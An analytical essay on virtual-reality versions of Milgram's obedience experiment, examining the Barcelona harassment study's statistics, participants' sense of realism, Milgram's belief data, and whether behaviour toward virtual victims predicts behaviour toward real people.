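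Studying how experience with virtual reality changes people's reactions would help test the theories, because they predict different effects. If social responses to machines depend on novelty, experienced users should react less to the Learner. *I Know It Is Not Real (And That Matters)* suggests the reverse, because experienced users notice fewer faults and so may think less often about the scene being artificial. Researchers would need to give participants several sessions in other virtual scenes before they met the Learner, rather than compare gamers with non-gamers, who also differ in other ways.

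Participants said they reminded themselves that the Learner was unreal. Another experiment could test whether this takes effort by having some participants remember a long number at the same time. If it does, the number should make reminding themselves harder, and more of these participants should stop. *I Know It Is Not Real (And That Matters)* predicts no increase in stopping, because its model treats the awareness of unreality as nearly effortless. An experiment could instead supply the reminders, with an on-screen message saying that nobody is in pain. If the reaction to the Learner is an alief, the message should do little to reduce sweating, even if it makes people more willing to continue.

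The easiest method to try would be Orne's, which used what he called quasi-controls, people who hear about a procedure and then show how they think a participant would behave. Researchers could describe the virtual experiment to volunteers and ask them to act it out at a desk with no Learner. If the volunteers also waited 20 seconds at question 28 and read the words again, the delays in the Cave would be poor evidence of concern, because people could produce them just by knowing how a participant was expected to behave.

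## Who stops, and how real the scene seemed to them

If people stop because the scene feels real to them, those who stop should report a stronger feeling of reality than those who carry on. Too few people withdrew from the London experiments to check this, only six in 2006 and another six in 2018. Neyret, Navarro and colleagues (2020) ran a version in Barcelona, reported in *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, in which half of the 60 participants stopped early, most of them at the same point. Those who stopped early reported responding to the scene as real much more than the others did, although the researchers had designed the study to answer a different question.

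### From a bar to a shock machine

The research began with a question from the US Office of Naval Research about military personnel who join in illegal or immoral acts out of loyalty to their group. Neyret and colleagues wanted to know whether a man would resist such a group more if he had experienced its behaviour as the victim. They measured the effect with Milgram's procedure.

The participants were all men, with an average age of about 25, and fewer than half were students. Each wore a headset and had a virtual body that copied his movements, so when he looked down he saw its chest and arms instead of his own.

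In the first session, 40 of the men sat in a virtual bar as one of a group of male friends. The friends complained about women, then one invited a woman sitting alone to join the table. When she refused, he became increasingly aggressive and others joined in. The scene ended as one man got up and walked towards her, saying he would bring her over. These men then went through the scene again, with their own earlier words and movements played back. Half saw it as another member of the group (the Group condition), and half saw it as the woman (the Woman condition). The remaining 20 participants, the Control condition, spent two and a half minutes in the empty bar.

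A week later, all 60 men became Teachers. The Learner was a virtual woman who seemed to be strapped to a chair at the far end of the room, and the experimenters were three virtual men with the faces and voices of the men in the bar. After the ninth shock she shouted, "Let me out of here!" One of the men told the participant to ignore her because "women are always exaggerating". She refused to answer the next question and told the participant that she wanted to stop. Another of the men then made a similar remark about women. If the participant gave the tenth shock, she screamed that they had no right to keep her there.

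In the 2006 study, a real man sat beside the participant. Here the people giving the orders were fictional, like the victim. A real experimenter watched the session, but she gave no orders, and a participant could end it at once by calling her name. This may be one reason so many more people stopped than in London. The virtual men's contempt for the Learner probably also made them easier to disobey.

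### Two clusters

All 60 men gave at least four of the 20 shocks, and 51 (85%) gave at least nine. After the ninth shock, the Learner demanded to be let out, and 18 men stopped there. Of the 33 (55%) who continued, two stopped after the tenth shock, one stopped after the 14th, and 30 gave at least 18.

An average would describe almost none of these people, since hardly anyone stopped in the middle. Neyret and colleagues therefore needed a statistical model that allowed for two clusters. They began with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the time until a machine breaks down, and treated each shock as a unit of time that a participant "survives" before he stops. Under a Weibull distribution, the proportion of people still giving shocks after *t* shocks is

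S(t) = exp(−(t/σ)^α)

where σ sets how long people typically last, and α determines whether they become more or less likely to stop as the session goes on. If α is 1, the risk of stopping is the same at every shock. If it is greater than 1, the risk grows.

If the data follow a single Weibull distribution, a graph of log(−log S) against log *t* is a straight line. The Barcelona data gave two roughly straight lines that met between the eighth and ninth shocks, so the researchers fitted a mixture of two Weibull distributions. In this model, each man has a probability λ of being an early stopper, and otherwise goes on to the end or close to it. The estimated averages were 8.1 shocks for the early stoppers and 19.7 for the rest.

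Neyret and colleagues also take the shape of the curve to suggest that a Teacher continues only while several conditions hold, such as his wishes to finish the experiment and to contribute to science, and withdraws as soon as one of them fails. They compare this to a chain, which breaks when its weakest link does, because the lifetimes of such chains often follow a Weibull distribution. The fit is weak evidence for this explanation. Weibull distributions also describe, as they note, how long English appeal judges stay in office and how long Roman emperors lasted before assassination or suicide, and a mixture of two such distributions can fit many kinds of data with two peaks.

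They also think there may be two kinds of people, those who stop near the victim's first objections and those who continue regardless. In the model, λ is the sum of an effect of the man's condition and a personal effect, and the estimated personal effects fall into two clusters. But each man was the Teacher only once, so his personal effect is estimated only from the number of shocks he gave in that session, and a man who stopped early has a high value because he stopped early. To show that he has a stable disposition to stop, the researchers would have to bring him back for another session with a different Learner.

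The script may also have produced the clusters. The Learner demanded to stop several times within two shocks. Anyone who gave the tenth shock had already overridden three of these demands, and she could add little after that. Most of Milgram's Teachers who went past the Learner's first loud demand also continued to the maximum. If the protests had intensified more evenly, participants might have stopped at more varied points and might not have seemed to be two kinds of people.

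### The effect of the first session

| Condition | Gave more than 12 shocks | Most common number of shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Group (relived the scene as another harasser) | 14 of 20 | 20 |
| Control (empty bar) | 10 of 20 | 20 |
| Woman (relived the scene as the victim) | 7 of 20 | 9 |

About half as many men went on past the protests in the Woman condition as in the Group condition. Neyret and colleagues summarise the result by saying that men in the Woman condition gave about half as many shocks, which is true of the median but not of the mean. If early stoppers gave about 8 shocks and the others nearly 20, whatever their condition, the means would be about 12 in the Woman condition and 16 in the Group condition.

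They analysed the data with Bayesian statistics, which give the probability of each claim given the results. Before the data were included, their model treated either of any two conditions as equally likely to produce more early stopping. Afterwards, the probability that the Woman condition led to more early stopping than the Group condition was 0.961. It was 0.803 for Woman over Control and 0.805 for Control over Group. So there is fairly good evidence that the two harassment experiences had different effects, but much weaker evidence that either differed from an empty bar. Fisher's exact test on 14 and 7 out of 20 gives a p-value of about 0.056, which supports much the same conclusion.

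The researchers assigned the men to conditions by their order of arrival at the laboratory, not at random. In the Control condition, 13 men already knew of Milgram's experiment, compared with 8 in the Group condition and 6 in the Woman condition. Adding this prior knowledge to the model did not change the results.

Neyret and colleagues think the difference arose because men who had taken the harassed woman's place in the bar scene identified more closely with the Learner and had also learned to see the three virtual men as illegitimate. Three participants in the Woman condition, and none in the Group condition, called the men idiots when describing the scene. The researchers compare this with a little-known version of Milgram's experiment in which the Learner was a friend the Teacher had known for at least two years. In that version, 3 of 20 Teachers obeyed fully, compared with 19 of 40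 when the Learner was a stranger.

The participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, although the researchers did not reveal the purpose until the end. A man who spent part of one session as a woman being harassed by men, and returned a week later to find the same men urging him to hurt another woman, could easily see that he was supposed to refuse. Someone who saw the harassment only as one of the men had fewer clues. But guessing cannot explain why ten men who had seen only an empty bar also stopped early.

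### Calling the Group participants back

The researchers had expected the Group condition to produce the most shocks, but they had focused on whether the Woman condition would reduce them. They had not foreseen that reliving the scene as a harasser might noticeably increase men's willingness to hurt a woman. After seeing the results, they asked all 20 men in the Group condition to return.

The follow-up took place a month after the study ended. It lasted 20 minutes and paid five euros, and each man went through the bar scene as the woman. Only five came, because the others were no longer available. The researchers later emailed all their participants, and none of the 11 who replied reported anything negative about the experience. That is only mildly reassuring, since most participants did not reply and people may become more callous without noticing.

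Everyone had already met the virtual Learner one last time, and she had told them that she was all right and had not suffered. Most of the men seemed relieved, but the meeting addressed only their distress, not any change in their attitude to women. Neyret and colleagues concluded that every man in the Group and Control conditions should have finished the study by experiencing the scene as the woman. *Sexual Violence in Virtual Reality*, a research review, recommends their account of the problem to anyone planning a similar study.

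It is uncertain whether the Group condition did any harm. Neyret and colleagues write that it "clearly increased" the number of shocks compared with the Control condition, but the probability of an increase was only about 0.8. They also do not know whether either experience changed how the men treated women outside the laboratory. Even so, it was right to call the men back on this evidence, because the follow-up took very little effort and the men had agreed to a study whose risks the researchers had not recognised.

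### Who found the scene real

Neyret and colleagues looked for other differences between the 30 men who gave fewer than 15 shocks and the 30 who gave more. The two groups did not differ in personality, attitudes to sexual harassment or experience with computer games. Of the 27 men who already knew of Milgram's experiment, 16 gave a high number of shocks, compared with 14 of the 33 who did not know of it. This counts against the suspicion, raised by the 2006 results, that people who know about Milgram stop because they know that refusing is admirable.

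The two sets of men also reported the same degree of place illusion. They differed in their ratings of plausibility, the feeling that the virtual events are really happening. After the shock session, the men rated this on seven questions from −3 to 3, such as how far their emotional responses had been the same as in a real situation and how far they had behaved as if the woman were a real person. Those who stopped early gave much higher ratings than those who continued. Neyret and colleagues call the difference "overwhelmingly clear", though they had not predicted it and say it needs another study.

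The wording of the questions probably accounts for some of the difference. Three of the seven are about how far participants *behaved* as if the situation or the woman were real. Those who stopped when the woman begged them to can easily answer that they behaved as they would in real life, but those who gave every shock could say the same only by implying that they would do it to a real woman. The answers are therefore partly a report of what participants had just done.

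The other four questions, about thoughts and emotions, are more informative. A participant can give every shock and still report that he was as upset as he would have been in reality, as many of Milgram's Teachers might have said. But these questions also ask him to compare his reactions with how he imagines he would react if the situation were real, and people are bad at predicting their own conduct in Milgram's experiment. Nobody rated how real the events seemed while they were happening.

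### Did disbelief come before the shocks or after them?

Perhaps the men who continued did so because the events did not feel real to them. Slater's theory predicts that such men would have little reason to stop, since people respond realistically only when events seem plausible. If so, a man who gives every shock shows mainly that the scene did not convince him, and his behaviour is a poor guide to how he would treat someone he believed was real.

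Giving the shocks could equally have affected the ratings. A man who gives a woman ten more shocks after she pleads with him to stop has done something uncomfortable to admit, and he can excuse it by saying that none of it felt real. Milgram described something similar in *Obedience to Authority*. He thought the conflict between obeying and hurting someone produced strain, which some Teachers reduced by denying that the shocks were painful or that the Learner was suffering. Denial should be even easier in virtual reality, because the victim really doesn't suffer and nobody can contradict the excuse.

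Continuing could also have lowered the men's ratings of how real the scene seemed without their making excuses. The men who continued spent longer with the Learner and had more chances to notice that she was a program. They also rated the whole session after hearing many more of her reactions, whereas the men who stopped early answered soon after her most dramatic outburst. The scene could have been equally convincing to both groups at the ninth shock.

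Neyret and colleagues prefer the explanation that a man treats his own arousal as a clue to whether the events are real. If he expects a screaming woman to upset him but finds that he is calm, he concludes that this can't really be happening and carries on. Of the causal chains they tested, the best-fitting one ran from the man's experimental condition to the change in his heart rate, then to the bodily signs he reported, his plausibility ratings and finally the shocks he gave.

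That comparison cannot rule out denial. The researchers considered six chains, which put heart rate, bodily signs and plausibility in every possible order, but all six ended with the shocks. Because none of them allowed the number of shocks to influence the ratings, even the best of the six could be wrong.

The heart rates only partly fit the explanation. After adjusting for resting heart rate, the researchers estimated that the Group condition lowered the men's heart rates by about 2.9 beats per minute compared with the Control condition (95% interval 0.5 to 5.2), which fits the idea that calm men give more shocks. But men in the Woman condition probably also had slightly lower heart rates than the controls, and they gave the fewest shocks. Arousal therefore can't explain why the Woman condition might have made men stop.

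Another problem is that the researchers used each man's heart rate from the last two minutes of his session, whenever he stopped. For a man who stopped after the ninth shock, those minutes presumably included the Learner's outburst and his decision to refuse, whereas a man who continued had by then heard her protests for some time and had perhaps got used to them. This alone could have given early stoppers faster heartbeats. A fairer comparison would use the same part of the script for everyone, such as the minute before the ninth shock.

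Arousal could also affect stopping and the ratings separately. An upset man may want to leave, and he may later report that he reacted as he would in real life because he remembers being upset. In that case, changing how real the scene seemed would change how many shocks he gave only if it also changed how upset he was.

Denial and the wording of the questions probably explain much of the difference, but disbelief may also matter, because belief clearly came first in the experiment with the animated face.

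Researchers could find out whether participants judge how real the scene seems before they decide to stop or continue by asking for ratings after the fifth or sixth shock, before the Learner demands to leave. Adding a few questions would be practical, because the Barcelona participants already answered one questionnaire aloud while wearing the headset. If the early ratings predicted who stopped at the ninth shock, participants could not have given them to excuse continuing past it.

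### What Milgram's participants believed

Milgram's Teachers had to judge whether a man in the next room was really receiving shocks, a question that the virtual experiments remove. Milgram acknowledged that some doubted it but maintained that only a fraction continued for that reason. His assistant Taketo Murata compared the Teachers' beliefs with the shocks they gave, but Milgram never published the analysis. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) re-examined it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*.

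Perry and colleagues report that in 18 of the 23 versions of Milgram's experiment, Teachers who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. If belief made no difference and each version was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The pattern was the same in Barcelona, where the men who treated the scene as real gave fewer shocks.

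Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, adds that the reanalysis covered 656 questionnaires and that 56% of the Teachers had defied the experimenter. Gina Perry told him that people who believed the Learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. If she meant odds, as researchers often do in such comparisons, the difference is smaller than it sounds. The odds would be two and a half times as high if, for example, 67% of believers and 45% of doubters defied the experimenter. That is still a large difference, but many believers would have given every shock.

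Perry concludes that most Teachers were defiant, and that wanting to spare the man pain was an important reason. The link between belief and defiance is consistent with this, but the questionnaires have the same weakness as the Barcelona ratings. According to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*, Milgram mailed his questionnaire with a report that explained the deception, so the Teachers knew the shocks were fake when they answered. Obedient Teachers then had a reason to remember having doubts, which made their conduct look better, while defiant Teachers had a reason to remember believing, which made their refusal more admirable. These motives could produce the link even if all the Teachers had been equally convinced during the experiment.

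### What they said straight afterwards

The interviews Milgram's experimenter recorded right after the sessions are less open to this objection. Hollander and Turowetz (2017) analysed 91 of them in *Normalizing trust*, from 46 obedient and 45 defiant Teachers. Jarrett (2017) gives their figures in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*. Of the obedient Teachers, 72% said at least once that the Learner had not really been harmed, which made this the most common explanation for continuing. Fewer than 25% mentioned the importance of the experiment, and about 10% said they were fulfilling a contract.

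But a Teacher who said that the Learner was not harmed may still have believed that he received shocks. One told the experimenter, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me." He may well have thought the shocks were real and painful, and trusted the experimenter to prevent anything worse. Another said, "I just figured that somebody had let him out", which means he thought nobody was being shocked by then. Only the second man resembles a participant in virtual reality. The first believed roughly what the experimenter had told him at the start, that the shocks would do no lasting damage.

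Trust of this kind also fits the theory that Teachers obeyed because they identified with the experimenter's cause. Hollander and Turowetz treat the interviews as evidence against that theory because so few Teachers talked about science. *A truth that does not always speak its name* (Haslam and Reicher, 2018) replies that the interviews support it, because the Teachers trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. But a person can trust a scientist without caring much about science, so the interviews alone can't settle the disagreement.

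Even an immediate interview took place after the last shock, and the interviewer was the man who had given the orders. Gibson, Blenkinsopp and colleagues, in *Just following orders?*, studied the same kind of recordings and found that Teachers emphasised obedience when the interviewer pressed them to account for what they had done. They argue that researchers should not treat such answers as plain reports of what the Teachers had been thinking. The same caution applies to Teachers who said that nobody had been hurt. Hollander and Turowetz themselves describe the Teachers as justifying their actions by presenting the situation as harmless, if uncomfortable.

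### Belief during the session

The Teachers' behavior during the session is better evidence, because it came before they had anything to explain. Each shock lasted as long as the Teacher held the switch down, usually about half a second. According to Milgram, some Teachers cut this to a tenth of the usual time, and later said they had been asserting their humanity. A man certain the machine was fake would have had no reason to do so. Another Teacher, at 375 volts, repeatedly asked the experimenter to check on the Learner, saying something had happened to him. He then asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility, so he evidently thought the Learner might really have been harmed. When the experimenter said yes, the Teacher went on to 450 volts.

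These cases show that some obedient Teachers took the shocks seriously, but not how many did. The other Teachers' stress does not show whether they did too, because the 2006 participants became stressed over a woman they knew was unreal. Milgram's Teachers reacted more strongly than the participants in virtual reality, which suggests that many of the Teachers at least thought the shocks might be real.

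The difference between being unsure and disbelieving matters when judging what a Teacher did. Milgram mentions a Teacher who denied that the shocks were painful but refused to try a stronger one himself. Milgram took the refusal as a sign that the denial was defensive. The man may instead have thought that the shocks were probably harmless and seen no point in taking the risk himself, even though he had already taken it with someone else.

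## Whether virtual behaviour predicts behaviour toward real people

Virtual and real obedience experiments can agree in several ways. The same share of people may obey in both, or a change such as moving the victim closer may lower obedience in both. The people who refuse to shock a virtual victim may also be the ones who would refuse to shock a real one. Only this last kind of agreement directly supports inferring someone's disposition from their behaviour in a virtual session.

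The same number of people could refuse in virtual reality as in a real laboratory whether or not one choice predicts the other. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people refuse in virtual reality, and that 40 of the same 100 would refuse in a real laboratory. If the same 40 people refuse both times, a virtual refusal predicts a real one perfectly. If the two choices are unrelated, only about 16 people would refuse both times, and someone who refused in virtual reality would have a 40% chance of refusing in the laboratory, the same as anyone else.

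A change in the situation can be misleading in the same way. Moving the Learner closer might make 20 more people refuse in each setting, but they might not be the same 20 people.

### Rates of obedience

| Virtual experiment | Gave every shock | Closest version of Milgram's experiment | Full obedience in that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| London 2006, Visible | 17 of 23 (74%) | Proximity | 16 of 40 (40%) |
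| London 2006, Hidden | 11 of 11 (100%) | Pilot with a silent Learner | Virtually everyone |
| London 2018 | 34 of 40 (85%) | Proximity | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Barcelona 2020 | At most 30 of 60 (50%) | Proximity | 16 of 40 (40%) |

When participants could see the Learner, full obedience was roughly twice as common in London as in Milgram's Proximity version. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues consider this an advantage because they wanted to observe people who were obeying. The Barcelona rate is closer to Milgram's, but Neyret and colleagues consider their study most similar to a different experiment, in which two accomplices pressed the participant to raise the shocks.

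We cannot tell from these rates how much difference it made that the Learner was fictional, because it was also easier to stop in the virtual experiments than in Milgram's laboratory. That should have lowered obedience, whereas knowing that nobody was being hurt and hearing milder protests from the Learner should have raised it. Even a virtual rate of exactly 40% could have resulted from these differences cancelling out.

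Using all of Milgram's prods might not have made more people continue. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam and colleagues cite a study that gave different prods to different participants, so that the fourth prod, "You have no other choice", no longer came last. It was still the least effective.

A virtual experiment also has no single real-life rate to reproduce, because obedience in Milgram's own versions ranged from 0% to 100%. When an apparently ordinary man gave the orders instead of a scientist, 4 of 20 Teachers obeyed fully. When the experimenter took the Learner's place and said he wanted to stop, every Teacher stopped.

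Even the agreement between the Hidden condition and Milgram's silent pilot is hard to interpret. Milgram's Teachers may have continued because a silent victim gave no sign of being harmed, whereas the Hidden participants knew there was no victim.

### Moving the victim closer

Comparing versions within one laboratory avoids some of these problems, because participants in both versions face the same experimenter and the same rules about leaving. In Milgram's laboratory, full obedience fell by 25 percentage points from the Remote to the Proximity version. In the 2006 experiment, it fell by 26 points from the Hidden to the Visible condition. Slater and colleagues describe their result as similar to Milgram's.

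The resemblance is less impressive than it looks. The virtual experiment had so few participants that a 95% interval for the fall in obedience runs from about −3 to 46 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one nearly twice the size of Milgram's. The virtual conditions also differed in more than the victim's visibility, because only the Visible Learner protested. Dambrun and Vatiné's video experiment is better evidence that visibility matters when the victim is not really suffering, since their participants also obeyed less when they could see him.

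Research on helping compares real and virtual situations that are more alike. Neyret and colleagues describe a study in which football fans were more likely to stop and help an apparently injured person who wore their own club's shirt. In a similar virtual situation, participants who saw one fan attack another were more likely to step in when the victim supported their club. Sharing a club with the victim therefore made people more likely to help, whether they thought he was real or knew he was not. But stepping in is less risky in virtual reality, where nobody can hit back, so the number who do it there may still be a poor guide to the number who would do it in the street.

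Neyret and colleagues also cite a virtual version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people give obviously wrong answers about simple shapes because everyone else in the group has done so. The virtual version varied whether participants believed the other group members were computer characters or representations of real people, and participants showed some conformity in both cases. In another version with robots, the group had no influence on participants' answers. These studies concern group pressure, and nobody in them is hurt, so they bear more on whether a virtual experimenter can influence people than on whether people care about a virtual victim.

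### Actors in Milgram's laboratory

Haslam and colleagues reproduced Milgram's experiment another way, without making anyone believe they had hurt a stranger. They rebuilt his laboratory as a film set and hired 14 professional actors to play the Teacher. Each actor first developed a character with a director, drawing partly on the actor's own life. The actors knew that their characters had volunteered for a psychology experiment but not what the experiment would involve.

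The actors responded as somebody else, unlike people in ordinary role-play. Hidden cameras filmed them on a working set in takes of up to 45 minutes. Afterwards the director talked with each actor about how the character's actions differed from what the actor might have done.

The researchers used five of Milgram's versions of the experiment. Seven actors were in the version where the Learner complained of heart trouble. Two were in a version where the Learner gave no feedback, two in a version where two other Teachers refused to continue, and two in a version where the experimenter left the room. The remaining actor sat in the same room as the Learner.

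All 14 actors went to at least 195 volts, and they stopped at 301 volts on average. The average was 345 volts in the corresponding versions of Milgram's experiment, but only 146 among people who predicted where they themselves would stop. The actors were therefore not just following the usual prediction that a decent person would stop early. Nine of the ten who heard the fourth prod refused to go on, much as Milgram's Teachers had.

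The actors also tended to go further in the versions where Milgram's Teachers had gone further, with a correlation of 0.59. With a sample of 14, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85. Only one actor shared a room with the Learner, so the study provides almost no evidence about the effect of closeness.

Group results cannot establish an individual's disposition. The actors' characters behaved quite like Milgram's Teachers on average, but nobody would conclude that an actor who gave 450 volts in character would do the same to a real person. The director's final conversation with each actor depended on distinguishing the actor from the character. Even if a virtual experiment matched Milgram's averages just as well, its participants might be showing how a Teacher would behave in that situation rather than how they themselves would.

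### Real and imaginary shocks

Experiments that compare real choices with hypothetical ones can measure how much it matters that the victim is imaginary. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each participant £20. In each of 20 rounds, the participant decided how much to spend on protecting a stranger from an electric shock. Spending £1 cancelled the shock for that round, and spending nothing gave the stranger the strongest one. At the end, the participant could multiply the remaining money by up to ten, so up to £200 was at stake.

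The researchers worked hard to make the stranger's suffering believable. Participants met the stranger, felt a mild sample shock, and then watched what they thought was live video of the stranger's hand reacting to each shock. The stranger was an accomplice, and the video had been recorded earlier while the accomplice received real shocks.

| Version | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | 26 | Said they would keep £1.53 on average |
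| Fully staged, with imaginary money and shocks | 15 | No significant difference from the real version |
| Real money and apparently real shocks | 20 | Kept £12.52 on average |

Every participant in the real version kept some of the money, but only 7% of those who read the scenario said they would. Of 88 people surveyed about the experiment, 74% wrongly predicted that participants would do less harm if the shocks were real.

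The gap is partly due to the format. The written scenario asked people whether they would keep their £20 or give it up to prevent all the shocks, while the real version let them compromise in each of 20 rounds. Someone who would never keep £20 at a stranger's expense might still keep 50p and allow a weaker shock. Participants who made hypothetical choices in all 20 rounds kept more than those who only read a description.

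The fully staged version is the most relevant to virtual reality. Participants met the stranger and felt the sample shock, but they knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary, and a blue screen replaced the video. They kept about as much money as people who believed that the money and shocks were real. Staging can evidently bring hypothetical choices close to real ones.

However, the groups were small. If the amounts varied as much in the staged version as in the real one, the true averages could differ by about £3.50 in either direction. The staged version also made both the money and the victim imaginary. Imaginary money is less tempting, but an imaginary victim gives people less reason to hold back, so the two changes may have cancelled out. In a virtual obedience experiment, the experimenter and the participant's payment are usually real and only the victim is fictional,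 so nothing would offset the missing concern for a real person.

Harm in real experiments seems to exceed harm in fictional ones in some comparisons and fall below it in others, which may be because different things become imaginary in each. FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people did more harm in the real version than they said they would on paper, because real money was at stake. Milgram's Teachers in the Proximity version did less harm than participants in the London virtual version, perhaps because they thought the man in front of them could suffer. Researchers therefore can't apply one correction to every fictional experiment. They have to ask what becomes imaginary in each one, and which choice it would have favoured if it had been real.

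### Virtual trolley problems

Most research comparing written and virtual moral choices has used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the switch version, a person can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man.

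*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) presented the footbridge version of the trolley problem in a virtual-reality headset. Participants stood behind a large man on the bridge, heard the people on the track shouting for help, and had ten seconds to push him with a joystick. Other participants read the dilemma and said whether pushing him would be acceptable and whether they would do it.

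In the first experiment, 70% of the 20 people in virtual reality pushed the man, while 10% of the 20 who read about the dilemma said they would. In a second experiment with members of the public, 30 in each group, the figures were 63% and 10%. Heart rates rose by about five beats per minute during the virtual dilemma but not during a practice task in the same headset, so excitement about the equipment alone does not explain the rise.

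The experiment cannot show whether the virtual-reality participants' actions or the readers' answers were closer to what people would really do, because no one in it faced a real man. The virtual version also encouraged pushing in ways that the written one did not. Participants first practised by pushing a virtual object when they heard a tone. On the bridge, a voice then told them that they could save the five by pushing the man and that, if they were going to push him, they should do it now. The voice added that it was their choice, but pushing was the only action anyone had suggested.

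Francis and colleagues checked whether the joystick was responsible by having another 40 people answer written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard, and found no significant difference. However, answering "yes" with a joystick does not reproduce the temptation to push someone in a virtual world to see what happens. Participants with more gaming experience were no more likely to push the virtual person, which counts slightly against that temptation as the explanation.

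Another problem with the second experiment is that the virtual group scored much higher on a measure of psychopathy (p < 0.001), even though the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. Psychopathy scores did not predict who pushed the man in that experiment, so the imbalance may not explain the result. But an imbalance this large is unlikely to arise by chance, which is a reason to want another replication.

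Other virtual trolley experiments have not always found a gap between people's choices on paper and in virtual reality. Francis and colleagues describe one by Navarrete and McDonald's team, in which most people chose to save the five in the switch dilemma in both formats. But Indrajeet Patil and colleagues found in 2014 that people made the sacrifice more often in virtual reality. They gave the same participants both versions on separate occasions, and many who had rejected the sacrifice on paper carried it out on screen. The order of the sessions affected the result, which could also happen when the same people are tested in virtual and real experiments. Pucci and Gagliardi also describe the findings in this area as conflicting.

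A few experiments have given trolley problems real consequences. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes one in which participants could take a meal from one child in a Ugandan orphanage to give meals to five others, and their choices determined real donations. More people chose to take the meal than said they would act in an ordinary trolley problem. According to the paper, the harm also differed, since losing a meal is less serious than being hit by a train.

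A change in a situation can have opposite effects depending on whether people imagine the situation or take part in it. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* reports on a game show that people either imagined or took part in. The person who would be targeted was either another player or a member of the audience. When people took part, more of them thought that the person deciding should press the button if the target was a player than if the target was an audience member. When they only imagined the game, more of them thought so if the target was an audience member. If the same is true of obedience experiments, a change that makes people gentler towards a virtual victim could make them harsher towards a real one. However, these were judgements about what someone should do, and people may not have acted on them.

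Trolley problems also make it hard to identify the disposition behind a choice. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* points out that saving the larger number always requires people to act, while following the rule against harm only requires them to do nothing. A person who pushes the man may care about saving lives or may just dislike standing by. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique of a leading theory of moral judgement, similarly objects to researchers automatically labelling action as utilitarian. In the obedience experiments, by contrast, people harm the victim by following instructions and have to break off to spare him. A tendency to act could therefore lead more people to push a virtual man and fewer to keep shocking a virtual Learner, regardless of how much they care about the victim.

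### Whether the same people refuse

The London and Barcelona experiments cannot show whether a person treats virtual and real people the same way, because no participant also played the Teacher with a Learner who seemed real. The nearest evidence comes from a 2018 experiment by Dries Bostyn and colleagues, which compared people's answers to written dilemmas with their choice about live mice. Participants thought that five mice were about to receive a painful shock and that they could redirect it to a single mouse, but the shocks were fake.

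People who only imagined the choice were about twice as likely to spare the single mouse as people who thought it was real. Individual participants' answers to written dilemmas did not predict what they did with the mice, though they did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision. This result may not apply to virtual reality, because a virtual Learner resembles a real one much more closely than a written question about a trolley resembles a decision about mice. But it does show that researchers should not assume people will act consistently across hypothetical and real situations.

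More encouraging evidence comes from experiments, cited by Slater and colleagues, in which people known to be prone to paranoid thoughts also had such thoughts about virtual characters. A stable difference between people can therefore appear in virtual reality, even though everyone knows that the characters have no intentions. But paranoia often involves reading hostility into harmless behaviour, which people can easily do with a virtual character. Refusing to hurt someone may depend much more than paranoia does on believing that the other person is real.

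Neyret and colleagues describe a study of men who had committed domestic violence. These men were initially worse than other men at recognising fear in women's faces, but this difference disappeared after they experienced a virtual scene from the body of a woman being abused by a man. The study shows that a virtual experience can affect men with a known history of violence, but not that their behaviour in virtual reality would have identified them as violent. To test this, researchers would need to put violent and non-violent men through the same obedience session and compare when they stopped. Even a clear difference might not reflect a disposition to harm, because violent offenders may also differ from other men in how readily they follow instructions.

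Personality questionnaires are a weaker substitute, partly because their results have been inconsistent. In the first footbridge experiment, people who scored lower on honesty and humility were more likely to push the virtual man, but no such link appeared in the second.

The different rates of obedience also limit how well a virtual session could predict real behaviour. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people would refuse to finish with a real Learner, as in Milgram's Proximity version, but only 15 refuse with a virtual one, as in London in 2018. In the best case for prediction, all 15 would also refuse with a real Learner, but so would 45 of the 85 people who gave every virtual shock. That is 53% of those who obeyed in virtual reality, barely lower than the 60% for the whole group.

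On these assumptions, refusing to shock a virtual Learner could be very informative, while obeying would tell us almost nothing. How informative refusal is depends on how many of the 15 would also refuse a real experimenter, which we can't tell from the totals. Some might have left because they were bored, or because they knew about Milgram and wanted to look good.

### Why the decisive experiment is so difficult

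A direct test would have each participant play the Teacher twice, once with a virtual Learner and once with a Learner they believed was real. Half the participants would start with the virtual version and half with the other. Researchers could then see whether the people who stopped in one version also stopped in the other, and whether they stopped at similar points.

Testing whether virtual behaviour predicts behaviour toward real people would require a comparison with participants who believe they are shocking a real person, which would involve the deception and distress that ended research like Milgram's. Neyret and colleagues say they do not know what their participants would have done if they had thought the virtual Learner represented an actual person who felt the shocks. They consider an experiment to find out ethically problematic because it would involve deception.

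Deception is also harder to maintain when people take part twice. Someone who has just shocked a virtual woman may suspect that the man in the next session is an actor. If the session with the actor comes first, the researchers must either leave participants believing for weeks that they hurt someone or reveal the deception and risk changing how they behave towards the virtual Learner.

A milder test looks possible, though. A Cambridge ethics committee approved FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment, in which people wrongly believed they were giving a stranger painful but harmless shocks. Researchers could add a session in which the same participants can pay to protect a virtual character, with real money at stake in both sessions. About 90 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between the amounts people kept in the two sessions. They would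 need to recruit a few more because some would see through the deception. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who seriously doubted that the shocks were real.

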